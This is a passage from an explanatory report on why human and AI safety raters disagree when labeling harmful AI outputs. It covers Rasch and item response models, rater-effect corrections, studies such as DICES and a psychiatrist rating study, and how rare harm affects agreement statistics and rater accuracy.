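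A rater whose idea of harm differs from that of the specialists who set the answers will have a low d-prime, just as a careless rater will. Two raters can also have the same d-prime while missing different kinds of harm, so the results need to be broken down by type of harm.

### Item response and Rasch models

When many raters label overlapping sets of outputs, a researcher can estimate the severity of every output and the behavior of every rater together. Item response models, which come from educational testing, do this with an equation such as

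P(rater j flags output i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the severity of the output, bⱼ is the rater's threshold, and aⱼ is the rater's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a flag rises with severity. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard version for tests, in which θ is a person's ability and each question has its own difficulty and discrimination. In the version for safety labels, outputs take the place of the people and raters take the place of the questions.

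The table below shows the chance of a flag for three imaginary raters.

| Rater | Threshold (b) | Discrimination (a) | Mild output (θ = 0) | Moderate output (θ = 2) | Severe output (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| Carla | 3 | 0.5 | 18% | 38% | 62% |

Ana and Ben differ only in threshold. They disagree mostly about moderate outputs, and lowering Ben's threshold by two points would make their expected behavior identical. Carla has the same threshold as Ben but flags mild outputs more often than either of them and misses more than a third of the severe ones. This low discrimination could mean that Carla is careless or is consistently judging something other than what the rest of the team means by harm.

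Rasch models give all raters the same discrimination. Many-facet Rasch models then add terms for other influences, such as how demanding each scoring criterion is. Rasch's followers consider the fixed discrimination an advantage, although it looks like a weakness. They treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured, and do not loosen the model to accommodate it (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*).

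A misfit statistic measures how surprising a rater's labels are, given the estimated severities and the rater's own threshold. A common version squares the difference between each label and its predicted probability, divides by the variance expected at that probability, and averages the results. The average should be about 1. Raters like Carla score higher because they flag mild outputs and pass severe ones more often than the model predicts. A difference in threshold alone does not raise the statistic, because the model already includes each rater's threshold.

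When flags are rare, a few labels can dominate this average. If Ben flagged a mild output, that label would add about 400 to the sum and raise the average over 1,000 labels by about 0.4. A researcher should therefore read the surprising labels before judging the rater. Surprises scattered across topics suggest carelessness, but a cluster in one topic suggests that the rater has a different idea of harm. *Rater effects*, a journal editorial, uses the term differential rater functioning for harshness that varies with an identifiable feature of the task, such as the criterion or the group of people being assessed.

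Sachdeva and Boudol tested for a difference over what counts as harm by adding a term for each combination of rater and question. They had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, using a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. Every model had a lower threshold than the median person, but 30 of the 90 added terms were statistically significant. Compared with what their overall thresholds predicted, all nine models were more willing to call a comment hate speech and generally less willing to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. A single threshold per model would have hidden this difference in how the models read the questions.

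Their study also shows that raters can agree with one another when using a scale that doesn't work. The models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the question about violence, but their use of the answer options did not follow the intended order, in which each stronger answer should require a more hateful comment.

A Rasch model also predicts how often raters should agree, given how severe the outputs are. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, part of the manual for a widely used Rasch program, recommends comparing this prediction with observed agreement. Agreement below the prediction is normal for untrained raters, while agreement far above it suggests that raters are not working independently. The manual's warning that raters who agree more than 90% of the time are behaving like machines is useless when harm is rare, because even raters who never flag the same output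 can agree on 96% of outputs.

If one scale of severity cannot explain the labels, a researcher can allow several. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues use a multidimensional item response model when raters' disagreement reflects different interpretations and not just error. One rater might respond mainly to insults and another mainly to threats. But each extra dimension requires more labels to estimate, and these are scarce when few outputs are flagged.

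No such model can detect an error that all the raters share, because it infers severity from their labels.

### Correcting labels for rater effects

Once a model has estimated each rater's threshold, it can adjust each score for the strictness of the rater who gave it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, did this with human ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had published. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The sources included AI systems, human writers, and the articles' own opening sentences.

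Agreement was modest. For summaries with two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 depending on the scale, but it did not show who needed retraining. The Rasch model showed that three raters tended to score low and three tended to score high, and that one of the low scorers also kept to the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the AI systems. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, but after the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored mostly by harsh raters who avoided the ends of the scale.

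Without an independent measure of the summaries' quality, however, it is uncertain whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a version that included all the sources. Comparing the sources therefore depends on the 19 separately estimated scales being comparable. The raters' estimated harshness also varied from source to source, which a single correction per rater would not capture.

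Corrections of this kind require raters to label some of the same items. If one team labels only medical conversations and another labels only political ones, the medical team's higher flag rate could come from lower thresholds or from more dangerous conversations, and no model can separate these explanations using the labels alone. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item, with enough overlap to connect everyone on the team. When harm is rare, some of the shared items need to be unsafe or close to it, because raters with very different thresholds will all pass an obviously harmless output.

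Correcting for differences in strictness does not remove disagreement over what is being measured. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 AI judges on Brazilian exam essays. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Calibrating the judges against human-scored essays removed the differences in average harshness. In the worst case, the share of essays that wrongly failed a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. The judges still disagreed about which essays were better, because shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount does not change their order.

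## Why do safety raters disagree in practice?

Studies have found that safety raters differ in how strict they are and in what they count as harm, and that instructions can lead them to judge different things. Few studies can determine how much each of these contributes to disagreement. All three can occur even in a small group of experts.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. Four models wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote which reply. After a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practicing together, they scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

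The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The variance between raters comes from differences in their average scores. The remaining variance includes the effects of carelessness and different ideas of what makes a reply good.

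| Factor | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
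| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These values are very low. For boundaries, only about 9% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's scores reflected differences between replies. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

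Like kappa, though, ICC falls when the items hardly differ. The psychiatrists thought most of the replies were fairly harmless, with average harm scores between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so the replies varied little. The low ICCs mean that one psychiatrist's score is a poor way to rank these particular replies, but the psychiatrists might still agree about a plainly dangerous one.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far each reply's three scores were, on average, from their mean. This distance is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 3, and 0.67 for scores of 5, 4 and 3. Raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), supporting self-harm (0.566) or colluding with delusions (0.564), and least about replies on ADHD (0.461). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points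 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). This measure also doesn't distinguish a strict rater from one with a different idea of harm, so it cannot show why raters found it harder to agree on suicide and psychosis.

### What the negative alpha means

An alpha of −0.203 means that the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries more than they would have if someone had shuffled all their scores and dealt them out at random. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured opposition, writing that when one rater scored high, "others systematically scored low". But a constant difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha even when raters rank everything identically. In this example, Rater B always scores two points below Rater A:

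| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rater B** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The squared difference between the two scores for a reply is always 4. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is lower, at 2.71, because it includes pairs of scores from the same rater, which are close together. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.71 = −0.47, although both raters think reply 4 is the best and the other three are equal.

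For the same scores, the variance between replies is 0.25, the variance between raters is 2 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11. A constant gap between raters lowers the ICC but cannot make it negative.

The psychiatrists' boundary scores also have a negative alpha and a small positive ICC. An ICC can be positive only if raters' scores rise and fall together on average, so the three psychiatrists were not generally ranking replies in opposite orders. The alpha is probably negative mostly because Rater C's average score was 1.69 points below Rater A's.

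Jafari and colleagues also point out that Rater C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases (96%) where Rater A gave a 4 for boundaries. But Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), so we would expect about 157 of those 170 cases even if the two raters' scores were unrelated. The comparison shows that C's scores were lower and hardly varied, but it gives almost no evidence about whether A and C would rank the replies differently.

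### Different standards for what an AI must disclose

The interviews are better evidence of construct disagreement. After the scoring, each psychiatrist spent 45 to 60 minutes explaining their approach. Rater C said that a reply earned a high boundaries score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A reply that urges the user to see a doctor but never mentions being an AI would therefore score high with A and low with C, regardless of how strict each rater was overall.

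The scale contributed to this disagreement. A score of 2 was for replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 was for replies that stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommends care, offers no diagnosis and doesn't mention the AI's role fits neither description. The psychiatrists had to decide which feature mattered more, much as the clinicians in DistressBench had to decide whether a reply must state that it recognizes distress. Asking about disclosure and referral separately might have produced far more agreement, though the psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether an AI should disclose its role.

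Jafari and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could test C's explanation. C gave 332 replies a 2 and the other 28 an average of about 3.6. If C applied the stated standard, most of those 28 replies should include an explicit reminder, and most of the 332 should not.

Rater C was the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy but saw the least harm in the replies. On both harm factors, a 5 is the safest score, and for severity it means "no foreseeable harm". C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest, and B was the strictest rater on harm. Jafari and colleagues read these scores the other way round, contrary to their own published scale, and conclude that C considered the replies both more harmful and less adequate than the others did. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models' strictness about hate speech also depended on the question.

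Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three clinical philosophies. In their account, psychiatrist A put safety first, B cared most about whether a reply would keep someone engaged and seeking help, and C emphasized cultural context. This is plausible, but only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so the study cannot separate the philosophy from the person's scoring habits. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so the study cannot measure how often they would have contradicted themselves. The study provides evidence of construct disagreement over disclosure and of large differences in average scores, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement was principled.

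### How groups of raters use a severity scale

Larger studies can compare groups of raters instead of individuals. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses two public datasets in which people scored harm from 0 to 4. One contains AI-generated images and their prompts. Its raters came from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender, and five trained raters also labeled each image safe or unsafe under detailed guidelines. The other contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity.

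Mishra and colleagues examined whether a group's higher scores correspond to greater severity. Since nobody can observe true severity, they compared the group's most common score for each item with either the trained raters' labels or the scores of everyone outside the group.

One of their measures, monotonic precision area, tests whether the share of items labeled unsafe in the reference rises with each step up the scale. The table below shows two invented groups.

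| Score | Share unsafe, Group 1 | Share unsafe, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| **Monotonic precision area** | **0.83** | **0.67** |

Group 2 scores lower because its 1s, 2s and 3s all mean the same thing. The other measure, weighted recall area, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. Rarity affects only the first measure, monotonic precision area. If 1% of items were unsafe, even the items a group gave its top score might be mostly safe, and its monotonic precision area would then be low.

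When Mishra and colleagues used the trained raters' labels as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, but their weighted recall areas were similar to those of other groups. They could distinguish safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but their middle scores did not track increasing severity as the guidelines defined it. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. These raters may use the middle of the scale differently, or they may have a different view of which violations are moderately serious. A difference in threshold alone would not explain the pattern, because shifting every score up or down would not usually flatten the middle of the scale.

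Black groups had the lowest values on both measures when the reference was the rest of the crowd, although they had not stood out against the trained raters' labels. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless raters should do badly against any competent reference. The pattern fits construct disagreement between Black raters and the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does. They also warn that low values can come from a misunderstood scale or a noisy reference, and that finding the cause requires reading the disputed items.

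In the toxicity data, rater groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision areas. Earlier analysis of the same data found that religious raters tended to give higher toxicity scores, which suggests that they had a lower threshold for toxicity as well as a different ordering of the items.

Demographic groups explain little of the disagreement over the images. Raters of the same ethnicity agreed only slightly more than raters of different ethnicities. The gap was widest for Black raters, whose Krippendorff's alpha was 0.257 among themselves and 0.230 with other raters.

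### Diverse raters of conversations and images

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall label "unsafe". About a third of the overall labels were "unsafe".

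An expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of conversations. Only the expert considered 30% of conversations unsafe, and only the crowd considered another 4% unsafe. Using the split from the previous section, 26 percentage points of the disagreement come from unequal flag rates and 8 from swaps. This looks mostly like a difference in threshold, but the majority rule creates part of it. If 45 of the 104 raters agree with the expert that a conversation is unsafe, the crowd's label is still "safe". A fairer test would lower the number of votes required until the crowd and the expert flagged the same number of conversations, then compare which ones they flagged.

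*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed these ratings along with ratings of 990 other conversations. Its statistical models account for each rater's strictness, meaning their general tendency to choose "unsafe", and for each conversation's tendency to receive that label. Letting the effect of severity vary between raters improved the fit slightly, so raters seem to differ in how strongly they respond to severity as well as in how strict they are. Race and gender had no clear effects on their own, but some combinations did. For example, the models estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe.

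One conversation may illustrate construct disagreement. A person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Because race alone had no clear effect across the conversations, a general difference in strictness does not explain such a large gap well. Black raters may have recognized a harm that some White raters missed or took less seriously. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and about seven of 350 equally divisive conversations would show such a gap by chance. Testing this explanation properly would require a model that lets the effect of race vary by conversation, which none of their models does.

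*A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement within and between groups of raters on the same 350 conversations. Overall alpha was around 0.2. White men agreed more with one another (0.218) than with everyone else (0.173), and they were the only group whose ratio of inside to outside agreement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, against about two to one for all raters, so they probably differed partly because they had a higher threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with people outside their group (0.134), so a company that recruited one Asian woman to represent the group would learn little about the others' views.

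Written comments reveal construct disagreement more directly. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images and analyzed their 5,372 comments. Some raters judged the prompt as well as the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others treated poor image quality as harm. One thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain", while another rater saw a distorted face as harmless. These raters had different ideas of harm, rather than one idea applied at different thresholds. But the comments can't show how common this was, because they accompanied only 16.8% of the ratings and a third of the raters left none.

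The wording of the question also affected how much groups differed. On a 0-to-4 scale, Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70 when asked how harmful they themselves found an image. When asked how harmful others would find it, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, so the gap fell by about half. The gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08. These averages could reflect different thresholds, different ideas of harm or both, but they show that a company needs to tell raters whose reaction to judge.

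### Is the disagreement error or information?

Some researchers treat disagreement as error to remove, while others want to preserve it because developers can learn from it how different people see harm. The three main responses depend on different assumptions about why raters disagree. Tightening the guidelines makes sense if raters find them unclear, adjusting scores makes sense if some raters are stricter than others, and keeping every rater's judgment in the data makes sense if raters have different views of what is harmful.

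Tightening the guidelines assumes that someone has the authority to define harm for the task and that raters can apply that definition even if they would define harm differently. This is reasonable when a company wants to know whether an output breaks its policy. It is less reasonable when the company wants to know whether the public finds an output harmful, because raters trained to give the company's answer would no longer be reporting their own opinions.

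Trained raters still disagree when they have detailed guidelines. In Mishra and colleagues' image data, an average of 4.09 out of five trained raters gave the same label, compared with an expected 3.44 if each had chosen by coin flip. Many of the images were probably hard to judge because they came from attempts to provoke unsafe output.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have resolved their psychiatrists' differences. They argue that the psychiatrists had already practiced together, that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgment, and that there may be no correct answer. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But 90 minutes is about 11 minutes for each of the eight scales, and Jafari and colleagues did not test whether clearer descriptions would help. Even if there is no correct answer about whether an AI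 should disclose its role, raters can still agree on whether it did.

Adjusting for strictness assumes that raters rank outputs in roughly the same order. Mishra and colleagues note that real scoring habits are often more complicated than the constant shifts and stretches that simple corrections allow. For example, rater C's average over all eight factors was 0.55 below rater A's, but adding 0.55 to all of C's scores would raise C's average harm scores above 5, the top of the scale, and push them further from A's. A separate correction for boundaries would add 1.69, turning C's 332 scores of 2 into 3.69. The averages would then match, but the corrected scores would still not show which of those replies C considered better.

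Keeping the disagreement assumes that it reflects stable, considered views. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, publishing scores by approach instead of averaging them, and having humans look more closely at outputs that experts disagree on. Mishra and colleagues suggest selecting, from every group, the raters whose scores respond most clearly to severity. That could remove careless raters, but also people whose idea of harm differs from the reference, so Mishra and colleagues advise against using their measures to exclude groups.

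None of these studies establishes how much of the disagreement is worth keeping. Aroyo et al. and Prabhakaran et al. both say researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences between raters from mistakes and the effects of poor task design. Having raters judge some items twice would help.

Even if a company keeps all the judgments, it must still decide whether to block an output, and any rule for combining votes favors some raters over others. If three people had judged the lynching conversation, the chance of a majority for "unsafe" would have been about 30% if they were drawn from the White raters and about 78% if they were drawn from the Black raters. A dataset that recorded only the majority label would not show how much that label depended on who was on the panel.

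## Does agreement measured on a sample rich in harmful cases carry over to ordinary use?

The 350 chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied are an enriched sample, meaning they include a higher share of unsafe cases than ordinary use does. Agreement on such a sample is usually a poor guide to agreement in ordinary use. Kappa and positive agreement both fall when harm is very rare, even if raters stay equally accurate. Raters may also become less accurate, because ordinary cases differ in kind from the selected ones and because people judge differently when they seldom see harm.

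### Too few unsafe outputs

Companies use enriched samples because random ones contain so little harm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 10 unsafe ones, and by chance the number could easily be 4 or 17. Some harms are more common. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) cites Facebook's estimate that 2 posts in 1,000 contained hate speech, so a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 20 such posts.

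Suppose two raters label 10,000 random outputs, and each flags 10, with 5 in common. Their positive agreement is 0.50. We can estimate the uncertainty from the 15 outputs that at least one rater flagged, ignoring the 9,985 that both passed. Both raters flagged 5 of the 15, which gives a Jaccard coefficient J of one third, with an exact 95% interval of 0.118 to 0.616. The formula 2J / (1 + J) converts this to an interval of 0.21 to 0.76 for positive agreement, so the raters could share anywhere from about a fifth to three quarters of their flags.

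| Random outputs labeled | Flags per rater | Shared flags | 95% interval for positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.21 to 0.76 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.29 to 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

Kappa differs from positive agreement by less than 0.001 in these examples, so its intervals are nearly the same. An enriched sample narrows the intervals with far less reading. If two raters each flag 100 outputs and 50 of those are the same, the interval for positive agreement is 0.41 to 0.59, whether they read 100,000 random outputs or 1,000 selected ones. But the interval from the selected outputs describes only agreement on outputs of that kind.

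Some statistical software makes kappa look much more precise than it is. SPSS and other programs compute the standard error of Fleiss' kappa with a 1979 formula. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, explains that this formula is valid only for testing whether raters agree beyond chance. With two raters and two labels, it reduces to 1 divided by the square root of the number of items, which is 0.01 for the 10,000 outputs and gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.52. Gwet's formula gives a standard error of 0.14 and an interval of 0.23 to 0.77, close to the exact interval. In Gwet's simulations, intervals from the old formula contained the true kappa only 56–60% of the time instead of 95%, even though no category was rare.

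Many researchers use a bootstrap instead. They draw 10,000 outputs at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method fails when raters share no flags. If each rater had flagged five outputs and none matched, every redrawn sample would also have no shared flags, so the interval would run from 0 to 0, whereas the exact method gives 0 to 0.47.

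If one rater flags nothing and the other flags ten outputs, positive agreement and Cohen's kappa are both 0. Researchers can't tell from the zero whether the first rater was inattentive or the second raised ten false alarms. If neither rater flags anything, both measures are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero, while percent agreement and AC1 equal 1. In that case, researchers should report kappa and positive agreement as undefined and give an upper limit for the flag rate. When raters flag none of n random outputs, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For 1,000 outputs that is 0.3%, so a sample without flags is still compatible with a prevalence of 0.1%.

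Reading more outputs does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, uses a study in which nine psychologists sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development. Kappa was 0.62 for all nine, 0.69 without one psychologist and 0.60 without another. Among the 36 possible groups of seven, agreement ranged from 59% to 72%. Separate teams would probably vary more, since any two of these groups had at least five members in common. The usual interval for kappa treats the raters as fixed, so it does not account for uncertainty about how well the company's other raters would agree.

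### Weighting a two-stage sample

Two-stage sampling makes it possible to use an enriched sample and still estimate agreement in ordinary use. A screen, such as an automated classifier, selects the outputs that look most likely to be harmful. Raters label these, or a large share of them, and also label a random sample of the outputs that the screen passed over. Each labeled output then counts for as many outputs as it represents:

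weight = 1 / the output's chance of selection

positive agreement = 2 × total weight of outputs both raters flagged / total weight of all flags from both raters

Suppose a screen selects 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and two raters label all 1,000. Both raters flag 60, and each flags another 20 that the other passes. Positive agreement is 120/160, or 0.75. The raters then audit 1,000 random outputs from the remaining 99,000 and disagree about one. Each of the 99,000 had a 1 in 99 chance of being audited, so this disagreement represents an estimated 99 disagreements among them.

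| | Selected by the screen | Passed over by the screen | All outputs (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Outputs labeled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each label | 1 | 99 | |
| Flagged by both raters | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Flagged by one rater | 40 | 1 | 40 + 99 = 139 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 99.9% | 99.86% |
| AC1 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Kappa | 0.73 | 0 | 0.46 |
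| Positive agreement | 0.75 | 0 | 0.46 |

Over all outputs, positive agreement is 120 / (120 + 139), or 0.46. A researcher who pooled the 2,000 labels without weights would get 120 / 161, or 0.75, and miss the drop. Percent agreement and AC1 are higher for all outputs than for the selected ones, because nearly all the added outputs are harmless.

The estimate of 0.46 depends heavily on that one audited output. If neither rater had flagged it, the estimate would be 0.75, and if both had, it would be 0.89. One disagreement in 1,000 is compatible with about 3 to 550 disagreements among the 99,000 outputs. Even assuming the raters would never both flag any of those outputs, the 95% interval for positive agreement runs from 0.17 to 0.74. An audit of 10,000 outputs that found ten disagreements would give the same estimate with a narrower interval of 0.35 to 0.58.

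A company can reduce this uncertainty by giving every output some chance of selection and raising that chance with the risk score, instead of dividing outputs into two groups. Outputs with borderline scores then receive weights below 99, so a single surprising label among them has less influence. A surprising label on an output with a very low score will still have a large effect.

Pinterest uses this approach to measure how much harmful content its users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so posts with more views count for more. *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI* (Pinterest Engineering, 2025) describes how the company uses risk scores to choose what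 to label while keeping the estimate unbiased. A language model supplies the labels, so the system illustrates the sampling method but does not measure agreement between people. The same weights would work for pairs of human labels.

Weighting cannot account for outputs that had no chance of being selected. If a company labels only conversations that users reported, weighting won't show how raters would judge harmful conversations that nobody reported. Outsiders also need the weights, or at least the prevalence, to interpret agreement on an enriched sample. In 2023, *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* identified only three platforms that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

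### Blatant cases and subtle ones

An enriched sample can also contain different kinds of harm than ordinary use does. When a classifier selects the cases, they are often blatant, because classifiers tend to find explicit threats and slurs more easily than bad advice in polite language. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test a diagnostic method only on very sick and very healthy patients. They call the resulting change in accuracy a spectrum effect, because it comes from the range of severity among the patients.

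Suppose each rater flags 95% of blatant unsafe outputs and 50% of subtle ones, never flags a safe output, and makes mistakes independently of the other raters. Only the mix of unsafe outputs differs between the two rows below.

| Unsafe outputs that are blatant | Sensitivity of each rater | Unsafe outputs both raters flag | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (enriched sample) | 90.5% | 83.7% | 0.93 |
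| 30% (ordinary use) | 63.5% | 44.6% | 0.70 |

Prevalence does not cause this drop, because the raters make no false flags. If a company adjusted for the rarity of harm by using the 90.5% sensitivity from its enriched sample to calculate the kappa expected at a prevalence of 0.1%, it would still overestimate agreement.

Enriching a sample can also lower agreement when researchers select difficult cases, as OpenAI did for its clinicians. Researchers therefore need to report both how they selected the cases and how many were unsafe.

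A random audit includes subtle cases in their true proportion on average, so the weighted estimate allows for spectrum effects on average. But if 1 in 5,000 of the outputs that the screen passed over is subtly harmful, an audit of 1,000 of them has about an 82% chance of including no subtly harmful outputs.

### More misses when targets are rare

Experiments show that people often judge the same item differently depending on the sample it appears in, which the examples so far have not taken into account. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching for an object in an image often miss it if it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe's team later simulated X-ray screening of airport baggage, people missed a considerably larger share of the guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. *Individual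 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images.

*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers judged the same cancers in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set with many cancers. Because the cancers were the same, differences in severity cannot explain the gap. If two raters missed harm at these rates, independently and without false flags, their positive agreement would be 0.70 in ordinary work and 0.88 on a set rich in harmful cases.

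Detection may be even worse at the prevalences that concern safety teams. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of target frequency, and that people found very few of the rarest targets. Under that relationship, a drop in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% would reduce detection about as much as a drop from 10% to 1%.

The effect can make a majority vote worse than one person's label. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more. Extra votes reduce errors on items that each person usually gets right, but increase them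 on items that most people get wrong. If all the cells were equally hard and the students made independent mistakes, a miss rate of 51.1% for one person would become about 52% for a majority of seven.

Two people who each miss 51.1% of unsafe items independently will both miss about 26% of them, and positive agreement leaves those items out.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that people may press the "absent" key too quickly even when they have seen the target. If so, letting them correct their answers should reduce misses. Lyu, Levari and colleagues note in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that later work has not supported this as a general explanation. Other researchers have proposed that people raise their threshold for reporting a target, give up searching sooner, or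 both.

### A broader idea of the target when it becomes rare

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 22 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who kept seeing the same share of blue dots did not change their judgments.

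The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, instructed them to be consistent, and paid some of them for being consistent. It also persisted when blue dots became rarer suddenly instead of gradually. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people called fewer dots blue.

Two of the seven studies are closer to safety work. In one, people judged 800 computer-generated faces, and when threatening faces became rare, they saw more of the ambiguous faces as threats. In the other, people acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues called this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change."

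A safety rater affected in this way would flag mild outputs more often as serious ones became rare. The low-prevalence effect would instead make the rater pass harmful outputs more often. A company therefore needs to know which effect to expect before it asks raters to be more or less cautious.

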